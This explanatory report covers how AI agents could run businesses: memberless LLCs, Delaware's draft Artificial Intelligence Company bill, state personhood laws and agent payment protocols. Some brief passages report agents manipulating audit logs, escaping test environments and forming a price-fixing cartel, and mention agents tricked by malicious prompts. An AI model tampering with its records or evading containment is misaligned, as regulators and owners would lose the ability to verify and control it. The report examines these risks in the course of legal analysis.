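When a company is wound up, whatever remains after its debts are paid normally goes to its members, but this company has none. Unless the agreement named someone else, a court would have to decide who gets the money. Property law has rules for giving abandoned property a new owner when nobody can trace the old one. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that AI systems able to copy themselves and do business independently would complicate those rules.

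### Members without power

In case courts require an LLC to have members, Bayern offers two ways to provide them without letting them interfere. In the first, the Founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, but no human owns either. Corporate law stops a corporation from voting its own shares through another company it controls. LLC statutes typically contain no such rule, and neither LLC would need to vote anyway.

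The second method uses human members who cannot realistically agree on anything. The Founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to join, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them promise, for another small sum, to vote no. That leaves at most 980 votes in favor, so no change can pass. Four friends could do much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

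Bayern contrasts these structures with an LLC whose Founder stays on as the only member. Such a Founder could normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take all the money. This power legally distinguishes a company with an inattentive owner from one with no effective owner, though the two companies might trade in exactly the same way.

If the four friends held equal shares, each would own 25 percent, the threshold at which the bank must identify an owner, so it would have to identify all of them. None of the 1,000 strangers would come near that threshold. In either case, the bank would want the name of one individual who manages the company, and the IRS would want the name of someone who can direct the company's money. A member who has no power under the agreement would not honestly fit either description.

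The memberless LLC is easier to start, because the Founder can obtain the tax number and open the bank account before leaving. The Founder's answers on the forms would all be true when given. After the Founder withdrew, the company would have 60 days to report a new responsible party to the IRS, which it could not do truthfully unless another human had taken control.

The bank might not notice the change, because it asks about owners mostly when a company opens an account. The account could therefore stay open after the last owner left, which is close to what the pessimists fear.

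Tax would also be a problem, because the default rules for LLCs assume at least one member. The Founder could avoid this by choosing corporate taxation before leaving. The company could then file returns and pay tax every year, as the optimists expect, without the IRS necessarily knowing that the company had no owner.

The main practical obstacle may be that a Founder who owns a profitable business has little reason to give it away, so memberless companies would probably come from enthusiasts or start out nearly worthless. Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, says that any existing person, natural or legal, can use the technique, which would allow one company to found another. An AI-operated LLC could in principle create dozens of memberless companies, but each would still need a willing human to get its own tax number.

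### One willing state

Bayern's argument does not need to persuade every court. US courts generally decide a company's internal affairs, such as who governs it, under the law of the state where it was formed. If one state allowed memberless companies, the others would probably have to deal with them.

This worried Lynn LoPucki, another law professor. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that a company would give an algorithm an identity under which it could trade and accumulate wealth while concealing that it was an algorithm. According to Bayern, LoPucki wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. LoPucki did not expect states to prevent such companies, because states compete for registrations. A state that banned them would lose business as companies moved their registration elsewhere.

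Reyes (2021) notes in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states had recently changed their business law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Vermont, for instance, lets a special type of LLC govern itself "in whole or in part" through a blockchain. States that compete for registrations can still supervise the companies they attract. Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that a Delaware draft bill would create a company for an AI agent to run inside a supervised trial.

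Daniel Gervais and John Nay were more hopeful than LoPucki. In *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*, they argued that the legal system may be readier for AI-run entities than many people believe. They wrote that giving an AI system a legal form could reduce bad behaviour by creating a target for legal action. This is a good argument for people who have suffered harm, since a company with a name and a bank account is much easier to sue than a program on an unknown server. It does less to answer LoPucki's worry about wealth, because nobody has a reason to sue a business that harms nobody and find out who runs it.

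Other states have moved in the opposite direction, but their laws mostly don't prevent Bayern's technique. Idaho's statute, as quoted in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, includes artificial intelligence among the things that "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI. But in a memberless LLC, the legal person is the LLC, so a Utah judge who let one sue over an unpaid bill would be recognizing a company's personhood, not an AI's. The sponsor of the Utah law said that it identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it", but companies are still legal persons in Utah.

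The Idaho law might reach further. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* cites a 2024 article by Linda Halsey, which argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI. If Halsey is right about the conflict, an Idaho court might let the ban prevail and refuse to treat a memberless LLC as a person.

North Dakota's law is weaker than its place on AI Frontiers' list of four states suggests. The original bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals and corporations, but legislators removed that prohibition before passing the bill. The enacted law contains only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

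Ohio's House Bill 469 would come closest to stopping Bayern's technique, because it would bar AI systems from managing companies. If it passed as introduced, Manfred could still fill in forms for a human owner, but it could not be Aineko LLC's manager. Under the bill, an AI system's assets would belong to the person responsible for it. This rule would be simple to apply to Conder, but much harder to apply to a Founder who had withdrawn years earlier. It is unclear whether the bill would affect an AI-run LLC that was formed in another state but sells to customers in Ohio.

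## Delaware's bill for companies managed by AI agents

Delaware is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would have to manage, whereas Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from managing companies. Delaware's company law matters well beyond the state because more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

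The Delaware General Assembly's draft of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), calls the new entity an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from some state rules.

The trial grew out of a 2025 resolution directing Delaware's AI Commission to work on such a sandbox. According to Government Technology, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. She then asked whether the state should allow it.

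Quinn reports that no legislator had introduced the draft by 19 November 2026. In its article *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the law firm Fasken expects the draft to come up when the legislature returns in January 2027. The bill would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house to pass, because it imposes a tax.

### From application to closure

Suppose a woman wants an AI agent to run a business that tests software for other companies. She could not own the AIC directly during the trial, because only entities formed under Delaware law may apply and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. She therefore forms an ordinary LLC called Heron LLC. If officials approve its application, Heron LLC becomes the sole member of a new company, Heron Testing AIC.

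The application describes the business, its risks and its benefit to the public, and lists the Delaware rules from which Heron LLC wants an exemption. It must disclose any convictions and lawsuits of key personnel, include a plan for ending the trial early, and prove that both companies have enough capital. Heron LLC must also swear that it can shut the agent down. The draft does not expressly require Heron LLC to name its owner, though the committee that reviews applications may request any further information.

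That committee has ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court. It normally decides within 30 days, and nobody can appeal its decision to a court. The governor and the secretary appoint six of the ten members and can dismiss them at will. Approval requires six votes, and the secretary and these appointees together have seven. However, any agency can veto an exemption from the rules it enforces.

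Heron LLC then files a public certificate that names the AIC, its member and its purpose, and states that an AI agent manages it. The AIC's name must contain "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. Anyone could therefore find out that software runs Heron Testing and that Heron LLC owns it, but not who owns Heron LLC.

The agent runs the business "without routine human supervision or intervention" and acts on the company's behalf. The draft counts the agent as a "person" only in its role as manager. Under the draft, the company owns the assets and only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name, although WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* reports that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits. If the agent stops working, Heron LLC must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

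Heron LLC also designates a member representative, a living human who can act for it. The representative doesn't have to own anything and could be a lawyer on retainer. The registered agent, which receives legal papers, must serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs and have someone generally present at a Delaware office. Heron LLC has five days to tell the registered agent about a new representative.

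Heron Testing may do business only with other entities, so the sticker shop and Luna's store could not be AICs. Before dealing with a customer, it must identify Heron LLC and disclose its own liability protections, when the test ends and how to complain. It must also say that Delaware does not endorse it. The disclosure rules would make it difficult for an AIC to trade on an exchange, because it cannot send disclosures to someone it cannot identify.

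The agent must document every action in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. Heron LLC keeps the records, including everything the agent receives or produces, for at least two years after the trial.

Heron Testing would still need a bank account, and federal rules would require a human in the controlling role, even though the company's certificate says that software manages it. The human owner or the member representative might qualify for that role, but the bank would have more reason to ask questions than it had with the sticker shop.

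The test must end within 24 months of registration. The programme lasts 30 months, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless legislators extend it.

The secretary of state can end the test sooner, and can order the AIC dissolved, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that Heron LLC is breaking the law or harming the state's residents. Heron LLC could appeal to the committee, but not to a court. Creditors and state officials can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC.

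An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this. So Bayern's founder could not withdraw from an AIC and leave it running for 900 years. But the draft doesn't expressly require an AIC to dissolve when its test ends. An AIC that had stopped offering its service might keep its money, at least until the act expired, and no clause covers what happens after that.

### The capital test

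An AIC has to be "adequately capitalized", which means that it meets five conditions:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has enough capital for its kind of business.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
5. Its cash, including investments that it can quickly turn into cash, at least equals that minimum.

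The secretary of state sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose she chooses $50,000 for Heron Testing, which has this balance sheet:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash | $60,000 |
| Unpaid customer invoices | $50,000 |
| Equipment | $20,000 |
| **Total assets** | **$130,000** |
| Bills and a loan | $45,000 |
| A customer's disputed claim | $20,000 |
| **Total liabilities** | **$65,000** |

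The fourth condition requires assets of more than $115,000, and Heron Testing has $130,000. The fifth requires $50,000 in cash, and Heron Testing has $60,000. It could pay Heron LLC up to $10,000, because any more would leave too little cash. If a lender took $15,000 of the cash as collateral, that money would no longer count, and Heron Testing would fail the test even though it still owned the money.

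The disputed claim counts as a liability even though the customer may not win. If its value rose to $40,000, the company would need more than $135,000 in assets, and Heron LLC would have to contribute just over $5,000. The draft doesn't specify how to value such claims, so a company near the limit could pass or fail depending on one lawyer's estimate.

### Who pays for damage

Section 81-303 would protect an AIC's members from the company's debts, as the law already does for owners of ordinary LLCs. Someone harmed by an LLC can sometimes hold its owner liable by showing that the company was merely the owner's tool or acted as the owner's agent. The section would also limit these arguments, so that neither alone would make an AIC's member liable if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act.

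Suppose Heron Testing's agent deletes a customer's database and causes a $5 million loss. Heron Testing met the capital test that day, so the customer cannot use these arguments against Heron LLC. Heron Testing has only $130,000, and other creditors also have claims on that money. The customer's best reply would be that a company with access to other people's databases needs more capital than Heron Testing had, whatever minimum the secretary set.

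Sections 81-402 and 81-403 could weaken this protection. They require a member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" and let the AIC's creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, they would make Heron LLC contribute nearly $5 million after the accident, which would cancel most of its protection. But under section 81-303, a member is not liable for an AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which rule prevails unless legislators rewrite the sections first.

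Even if the customer won that argument, Heron LLC might not have the money to pay. It had to show adequate capital when it applied, but its human owner has the usual protection from its debts. Individuals cannot be members during the trial period, so at least two companies would separate each participant's human owners from an injured customer.

A member that used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law is liable no matter how much capital the AIC has. The draft defines "willful" to include cases where the member should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. A member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

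The rule about purpose gives members a reason to read the records. If an AIC that stocks office fridges agreed to an onion contract like the one Claudius and Cash nearly made, a court might well decide that the member should have noticed. Members face less risk when an AIC breaks the law within its purpose. If an AIC that sells bottled water wholesale joined a cartel, as agents did in Vending-Bench Arena, a member who knew nothing about it would not have "used" the AIC to fix prices.

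The AIC itself could not easily plead ignorance. The draft presumes that the AIC knows any fact its agent could derive from its training, probably including the ban on onion futures. It also presumes the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. This could help in Delaware cases that depend on intent, but a state cannot change what federal securities law requires. Fasken considers it uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

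### How much an AIC could accumulate

The draft sets a minimum for an AIC's capital but does not limit its capital, revenue, assets or retained profit. An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It may not pay out money that it needs to stay adequately capitalized, and it is not required to pay out the rest. It cannot sell shares to investors, because it can have only one member, but it can borrow.

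Either the agent or the member may decide to make a distribution. The agent could therefore keep all the profit in the business, which was the fastest way to grow in the earlier examples, until Heron LLC decided otherwise. Heron LLC may read every record, withdraw anything above the required capital, and dissolve the company at any time, keeping whatever remains after the debts are paid. This is arrangement (a) if someone at Heron LLC monitors the company, and otherwise arrangement (b).

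However, an operating agreement could apparently take most of these powers away from Heron LLC. The draft lists the rules that an agreement may not change, including dissolution when no member remains and the payment of leftover assets to the member. The list omits the member's powers to read the records, order distributions and dissolve the company at will. An agreement might remove all three and require the agent's consent to any amendment, which would leave the member as powerless as Bayern's 1,000 strangers. The committee could reject such an agreement, but applicants only have to submit their agreements if it requests them.

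An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, but the bill does not stop it from owning an ordinary company. An AIC may do whatever is necessary or convenient for its stated purpose, so a purpose that included buying businesses would probably allow it to own one. An ordinary subsidiary would not need "AIC" in its name, and it would not have to make the disclosures or keep the signed records. It could sell to individuals, and it could outlast the trial, since Heron LLC would receive it with the other leftover assets. The capital test would limit the investment at first, because shares in a subsidiary are not cash. With the balance sheet above, Heron Testing could spend only $10,000 on a subsidiary.

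The AIC might buy Heron LLC from its human owner. The two companies would then own each other, like Bayern's pair of LLCs. Heron Testing would still have a member, so it would not dissolve automatically, and its public certificate would still be correct because the member's name would not have changed. The secretary could dissolve Heron Testing for acting outside its approved application or against public policy, but she would first have to learn of the purchase. A rule that every AIC must have a human beneficial owner would prohibit this arrangement.

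During the trial, the deadline would limit growth more than the capital rules would. A company that started with $100,000 and earned 10 percent a month, with no tax or payouts, would have about $985,000 after 24 months. Very few agents in the experiments so far earned close to that rate. But Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move AICs into permanent law if the trial goes well, according to Spotlight Delaware. The draft gives AICs perpetual duration, subject to other Delaware law, so without the sandbox they could keep growing indefinitely.

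Regulators could watch this happen, but the public would struggle to find out how large an AIC had become, even though it could easily find out that the AIC exists. The draft exempts the records that participants submit from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials may share those records with federal agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but do not have to. The committee must publish a final report, which need not reveal any company's assets.

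Regulators would also depend on records that the agent writes. Fasken cites recent reports of agents manipulating audit logs, and questions how officials could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence. It also describes limits built into the agent's software and a check of each proposed action against those limits. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* reports that an attorney would review the logs. None of these safeguards is in the June draft, so they may come from a later version.

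### The case for AICs

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban on autonomous commerce would fail. They expect such businesses to move offshore, onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach, if the United States offers no legal form that holds them accountable. They say a legal form would make an agent's conduct visible and, as Nay also argued in a 2023 *Science* essay, give plaintiffs an entity to sue. Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, adds that agents already carry out transactions with no clear party accountable when things go wrong.

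An AIC's customers would benefit from knowing that they were dealing with software and that the company was supposed to hold a minimum amount of cash.

The proposal is less convincing as a way to make AI-operated businesses in general visible. An owner can already let an agent run an ordinary LLC without the label, disclosures, deadline or $1,000 annual AIC tax. Someone who prefers anonymous offshore infrastructure is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the attorney general. The trial would therefore mostly attract businesses that do not mind the attention.

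In return, companies would mainly get legal protection. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that companies would join in order to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the state is trying to shield anyone. WHYY quotes her as saying, "We're trying to define where exactly liability lands". Under Section 81-303, liability usually falls on the AIC, and the critics object to this.

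### The case against

Andrew Baker, a law professor, expects the bill to create "an overly generous liability shield" that lacks a well-developed reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the protection would encourage companies to use riskier models. David Hoffman, another law professor, calls the idea "a solution in search of a problem". An ordinary LLC already lets an owner use an agent and limits the owner's liability, which supports Hoffman's view.

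Fasken also sets out the objection that fear of damages is only part of what deters wrongdoing in business. Managers also worry about their jobs, reputations and prison, and they have consciences. An AIC could operate without any human decision-maker who has these reasons to behave well. Critics have asked whether AICs should need insurance or a parent company's guarantee, and whether riskier businesses should need more capital. These measures would help the customer with the deleted database more than a $50,000 minimum would.

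Reports of agents escaping their test environments have also alarmed some legislators. Callahan replies that those were sealed computing environments, while Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules, and that the difference is "like a firewall and a fire code". The distinction is correct, but the legal rules still depend on the owner being able to shut down an agent that misbehaves.

Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees from companies provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of entity would be a huge benefit to the state.

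Norm Ai's role has drawn separate criticism. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the trial wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building its framework. Nay is not on the subcommittee, but he and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a public-private partnership led by his company. Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September, Delaware Public Media reports. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements they had. Norm Ai sells compliance technology and could gain much more than $10,000 if AICs became common.

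### The letter from Congress

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. Comer was concerned that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

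WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* adds that Comer warned of "regulatory capture", in which hidden interests use the state's AI rules to lock out competitors. He requested documents going back to 1 January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", and set a deadline of 9 November. The French article *Aucun humain aux commandes*, citing the *Financial Times*, says that he also noted Zeberkiewicz's past work for Facebook and hinted at a federal law to limit state initiatives on AI. Zeberkiewicz's law firm replied that practising lawyers have always helped to write Delaware's company statutes.

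Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Three days after Comer sent it, Meyer pointed out that an election was five days away and said he would wait "till the political winds die down". He does not seem to have answered publicly since.

The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Comer will lose his chairmanship in January. His successor may not pursue the letter, although Foley & Lardner, in *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, expects the new majority to hold more hearings on AI. The firm also thinks Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws.

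State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media in late October that the full AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not yet sent it to the governor or the legislature.

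## Payment systems for AI agents and the person behind them

Whether an AI agent runs an ordinary LLC or a Delaware AIC, the business has to pay suppliers and collect money from customers. Most payment systems are designed for a human to approve each payment. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026), a staff note from the International Monetary Fund, describes the liability for agents' payments and their legal status as uncertain. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* reports that, according to the note, the usual identity and login checks are meant for people who explicitly approve their payments.

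Technology and payment companies are building payment systems that AI agents can use. Some link the agent to a person's existing card or account, while others let it pay directly from a stablecoin wallet.

### AP2 and signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets merchants and payment companies check that a user authorised what an agent is buying. It relies on mandates, digital documents that state what the agent may buy or pay. A cryptographic signature on each mandate shows who approved it and reveals any later change.

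The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and places the order. The credential provider, which could be a digital wallet, controls access to the user's payment details. The merchant sells the goods, and its payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user approves a mandate. Because the agent could be an attacker, the trusted surface must run on predictable code, not a language model. One company may fill several or all of these roles.

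Suppose the owner of the sticker shop wants her agent to buy vinyl sheets overnight for at most $200:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one describing the purchase she would accept and the other the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, a code that lets others recognise its signature.
2. The owner reads the limits on the trusted surface and signs.
3. The agent finds suitable vinyl for $180, and the merchant signs a description of the order.
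4. The agent fills in two "closed" mandates for that exact order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the order, so the mandates would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
5. The credential provider compares the payment mandate with the owner's limits and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the purchase mandate in the same way.
6. The processor confirms that the credential is for this order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

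If the owner is available, she can review the finished order and sign it herself, much as she would at an ordinary online checkout. According to the documentation of UCP, a companion standard for online shopping, the purchase mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

An open mandate authorizes one purchase, and the agent may try again only if the first attempt was rejected. The specification recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but it sets no maximum period and describes no way to cancel a mandate early. The credential provider could still refuse to release the payment details.

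These rules suit a shopper better than a business. The owner of a shop that made 20 purchases a day would have to approve about 600 pairs of mandates a month. However, merchants and payment companies may also accept mandates signed by an agent provider on a trusted list, in which case the provider vouches for the user's consent.

The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google has given the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that oversees passkeys, and that version 0.2 adds purchases without a human present. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the protocol further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

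### Agents with cards

AP2 shows that somebody approved a purchase, but not who that person is. With a card payment, the issuer identified the cardholder when it opened the account. The card networks' own schemes for agents also start from an existing card.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, according to the technical paper *Provable Authority* (2026). Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links a person's identity, their instructions and the agent's actions. The cardholder, merchant and card issuer can all consult it in a dispute, though each sees only the details it needs.

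OpenAI and Stripe use a token that stands in for the cardholder's payment details. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that the token has a maximum amount and an expiry date, and works only in one currency, at one merchant and for one checkout.

These schemes may converge. EMVCo, which sets the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer had authorised the agent to do, information they do not routinely share with one another today.

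### x402 and stablecoin wallets

With x402, the payer needs no card and no earlier relationship with the seller. The protocol is named after code 402, "Payment Required", a standard web server reply that went unused for decades. The crypto company Coinbase developed x402 and gave it to a new foundation, which began operating in July 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts the new foundation, lists 40 members for it, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

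The current specification of x402, version 2, uses market data priced at one cent as its example:

1. An agent requests the data from a web server.
2. The server replies that it wants one cent in the stablecoin USDC, and gives a wallet address and a time limit of 60 seconds.
3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a payment authorisation signed with its wallet's private key. The authorisation names both wallets and the amount, and is valid for just over a minute. It also contains a number that works only once, so nobody can collect the payment twice.
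4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, the balance, the amount and the dates, and then submits the payment to the blockchain.
5. The server sends the data and a reference for the payment.

Coinbase, which runs one of the facilitators, says payments settle in about a second. It charges sellers a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand each month. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that conventional processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, so a one-cent sale by card would lose money.

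x402 messages identify the payer and the seller by wallet address and contain no names. The specification leaves budgets to the payer's software. Coinbase's software lets a wallet's owner cap single payments and total spending, and restrict which sellers the agent may pay. Coinbase also checks both wallets in every payment against US sanctions lists and for other signs of risk, which x402 doesn't require. This screening can flag an address with a suspicious history, but it doesn't establish who runs an ordinary business.

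Circle, the company that issues USDC, describes x402 as a negotiation protocol rather than a payment system, because it does not determine how the money moves. The specification allows bank transfers as well as blockchains. A business that used x402 with a bank account would first have to pass the bank's identity check.

So far the sums are small. Assodigitale's *Nasce la x402 Foundation*, an Italian article from July 2026, cites x402's own website for a count of about 75 million payments in 30 days, worth $24 million in total, or 32 cents each on average. Visa handles that amount of money in less than a minute. The data service DefiLlama recorded only $572,000 over 30 days, apparently because it measures something narrower.

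Even by the higher count, the 22,000 sellers took in an average of about $1,090 each. To earn $10 million, a seller would need more than 31 million payments of 32 cents, as many as the entire system handles in nearly two weeks.

### Who is identified and who pays for mistakes

The table compares an AP2 purchase by card with an x402 payment from a stablecoin wallet.

| | AP2 with a card | x402 with a stablecoin wallet |
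|---|---|---|
| Who is identified | The cardholder; the agent has a key | Nobody by name; each side has a wallet address |
| By whom and when | The card issuer, when it opened the account | Nobody within x402; an exchange or wallet company may identify a customer who opens an account or buys stablecoins |
| Who sets limits | The user, in the mandates | The wallet's owner, if the software allows it |
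| Who can stop the agent | The credential provider or card issuer, by refusing payment; mandates also expire | The owner, by withdrawing the agent's access or money |
| Who bears a disputed charge | Depends on card rules and the law | The payer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and the companies saw, but the specification does not cover how to resolve a dispute. Card networks generally protect cardholders from unauthorised charges, but if an agent orders the wrong thing, the charge may count as authorised because the cardholder gave the agent access to the card. Some US consumer protections do not cover business accounts, so the sticker LLC would depend more on its contract with the card issuer.

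At a hearing in June 2026, US Representative Bill Foster raised concerns about whether there was enough legal certainty for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

Ordinary x402 payments cannot be reversed once they settle. The buyer has no right to a chargeback, in which a card issuer takes money back from a merchant, and gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new payment. Other blockchain payments carry the same risk. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000.

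### Getting paid

A business accumulates capital from the payments it receives, and receiving money usually involves more checks than spending it. For example, a shop that accepts cards needs a payment processor account and a bank account for its payouts.

When US banks check identity, they must treat the person who opens an account as the customer. A "person" can be a human, a company or another body with legal personality. If someone opens an account for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the human who opens it is the customer. The same would presumably apply to an AI agent. A bank could let the agent operate an account, but the customer would be the human or company behind it. An LLC would go through the same checks as the sticker shop.

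Stripe, one of the largest payment processors, asks for much the same information. A US company must generally give its legal name, address and tax number, along with details of a human representative and anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company. Xu thinks an agent cannot meet such requirements by itself.

With x402, the buyer's stablecoins go straight to a wallet address the seller chooses, and Coinbase never holds them in transit. The address may belong to a Coinbase account or to a wallet whose keys the seller holds. Coinbase's directory lists a service after its first successful payment, and the seller does not have to fill in a form. Converting the stablecoins to dollars is a separate step, and regulators generally require exchanges to identify customers who do this.

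An AI-operated business that sells by card has therefore named a human before it earns anything, while one that sells through x402 may not have to name one until it wants to convert its earnings to dollars.

### Accounts marketed for agents

Several companies now sell accounts or wallets for AI agents. One of them, Bank of Bots, describes agents as its primary customers and has announced what it calls the world's first loan issued to and managed by an AI agent. According to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*, the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own key and received USDC in a wallet, but its human operator was the one who had passed the identity check.

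Bank of Bots presents credit as a way for agents to keep working when their wallets run out. An agent like Automaton could use such a loan to keep running through a week when it earned too little, though it would then have to repay the debt as well as pay for its computing. If it never repaid, the lender would presumably have to pursue the operator, because nobody can collect damages from software, as the legal commentary on Mondaq notes.

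MoonPay (2026) advertises "permissionless" wallets for agents, with virtual accounts that can receive bank payments in the US, the EU and the UK. The company also says that a user first verifies and funds the wallet, and that a human must complete any identity check an underlying service requires. Oobit, which sells payment cards for agents, accepts only businesses whose identity it has verified, according to The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable corporate cards for AI agents*.

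Ant International's business account comes closer to treating the agent as the account holder. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* describes it as an account that an agent can hold. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity, and the business can step in. Ant also promises to cover all losses if an agent misreads an instruction or is tricked by a malicious prompt.

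Other products make the owner's role more obvious. Rain sells "vaults" that an owner fills with money for an agent to spend. In the company's example, described in The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Vaults for AI agent payments*, a bakery owner puts in $5,000, allows payments only to suppliers and asks to approve anything above $1,500. The agent pays two suppliers $640 and $800 without asking, but Rain holds a $2,400 equipment purchase until the owner approves it. For each purchase, Rain issues a Visa or Mastercard number with a fixed amount, merchant and expiry date.

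Stripe lets agents work with a business's existing account. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes one customer, Kubrio, a children's creative platform. Its founder, Vlad Stan, is its only employee. Each morning, an agent called Stash reviews the company's balances, subscriptions and refunds, and Stan reads its report. He plans to let Stash pay contractors too but will still approve every payment, so this is arrangement (a), with an owner in charge.

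Businesses like Kubrio are becoming more common. Stripe reports that the number of people running a business alone who earned over $1 million more than doubled from 2023 to 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, solo founders set up 63 percent of the corporations formed through its incorporation service. Stripe also says that many of these founders rely on agents, though it has an interest in saying so. Because they work alone, no colleague would notice if one of them stopped reading the morning report.

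### Regulators and standard setters

Official bodies mostly discuss agents as a new way for an existing customer to pay. According to Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026), the IMF observes that current systems require every payment order to be traceable to an account holder's clear instruction. When an agent decides what to buy, the account holder has given only a general mandate, which raises questions about consent and liability. Despite the headline, the IMF does not oppose such payments, but suggests letting AI help to form decisions while fixed rules govern authorisation and settlement.

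Sources disagree somewhat about whether the law has to change. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility, and that what is missing is reliable proof that someone authorized an agent. GLEIF's business is identification, so it has a reason to define the problem this way. The law firm Fenwick is less confident. Its *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* warns that laws written for human decisions may not fit, and that it is unsettled how US states' licensing rules for money transmitters apply.

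GLEIF's view is persuasive on who owns the money, while Fenwick's doubts matter more when an agent causes a loss that nobody intended.

Identifying who is behind an agent's payment also remains an unsolved problem. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a conflict between the internet's privacy norms and banks' demand for names. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody can yet reliably confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction. Shikiar is promoting his organisation's standards as the answer, but the x402 specification supports his claim, since a seller learns only the payer's wallet address.

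### Whether every large sum meets an identified person

Optimists can argue that an AI-operated business could not accumulate much money without some person being identified. This is close to true for money in banks, because a business must name a human before it can open an account.

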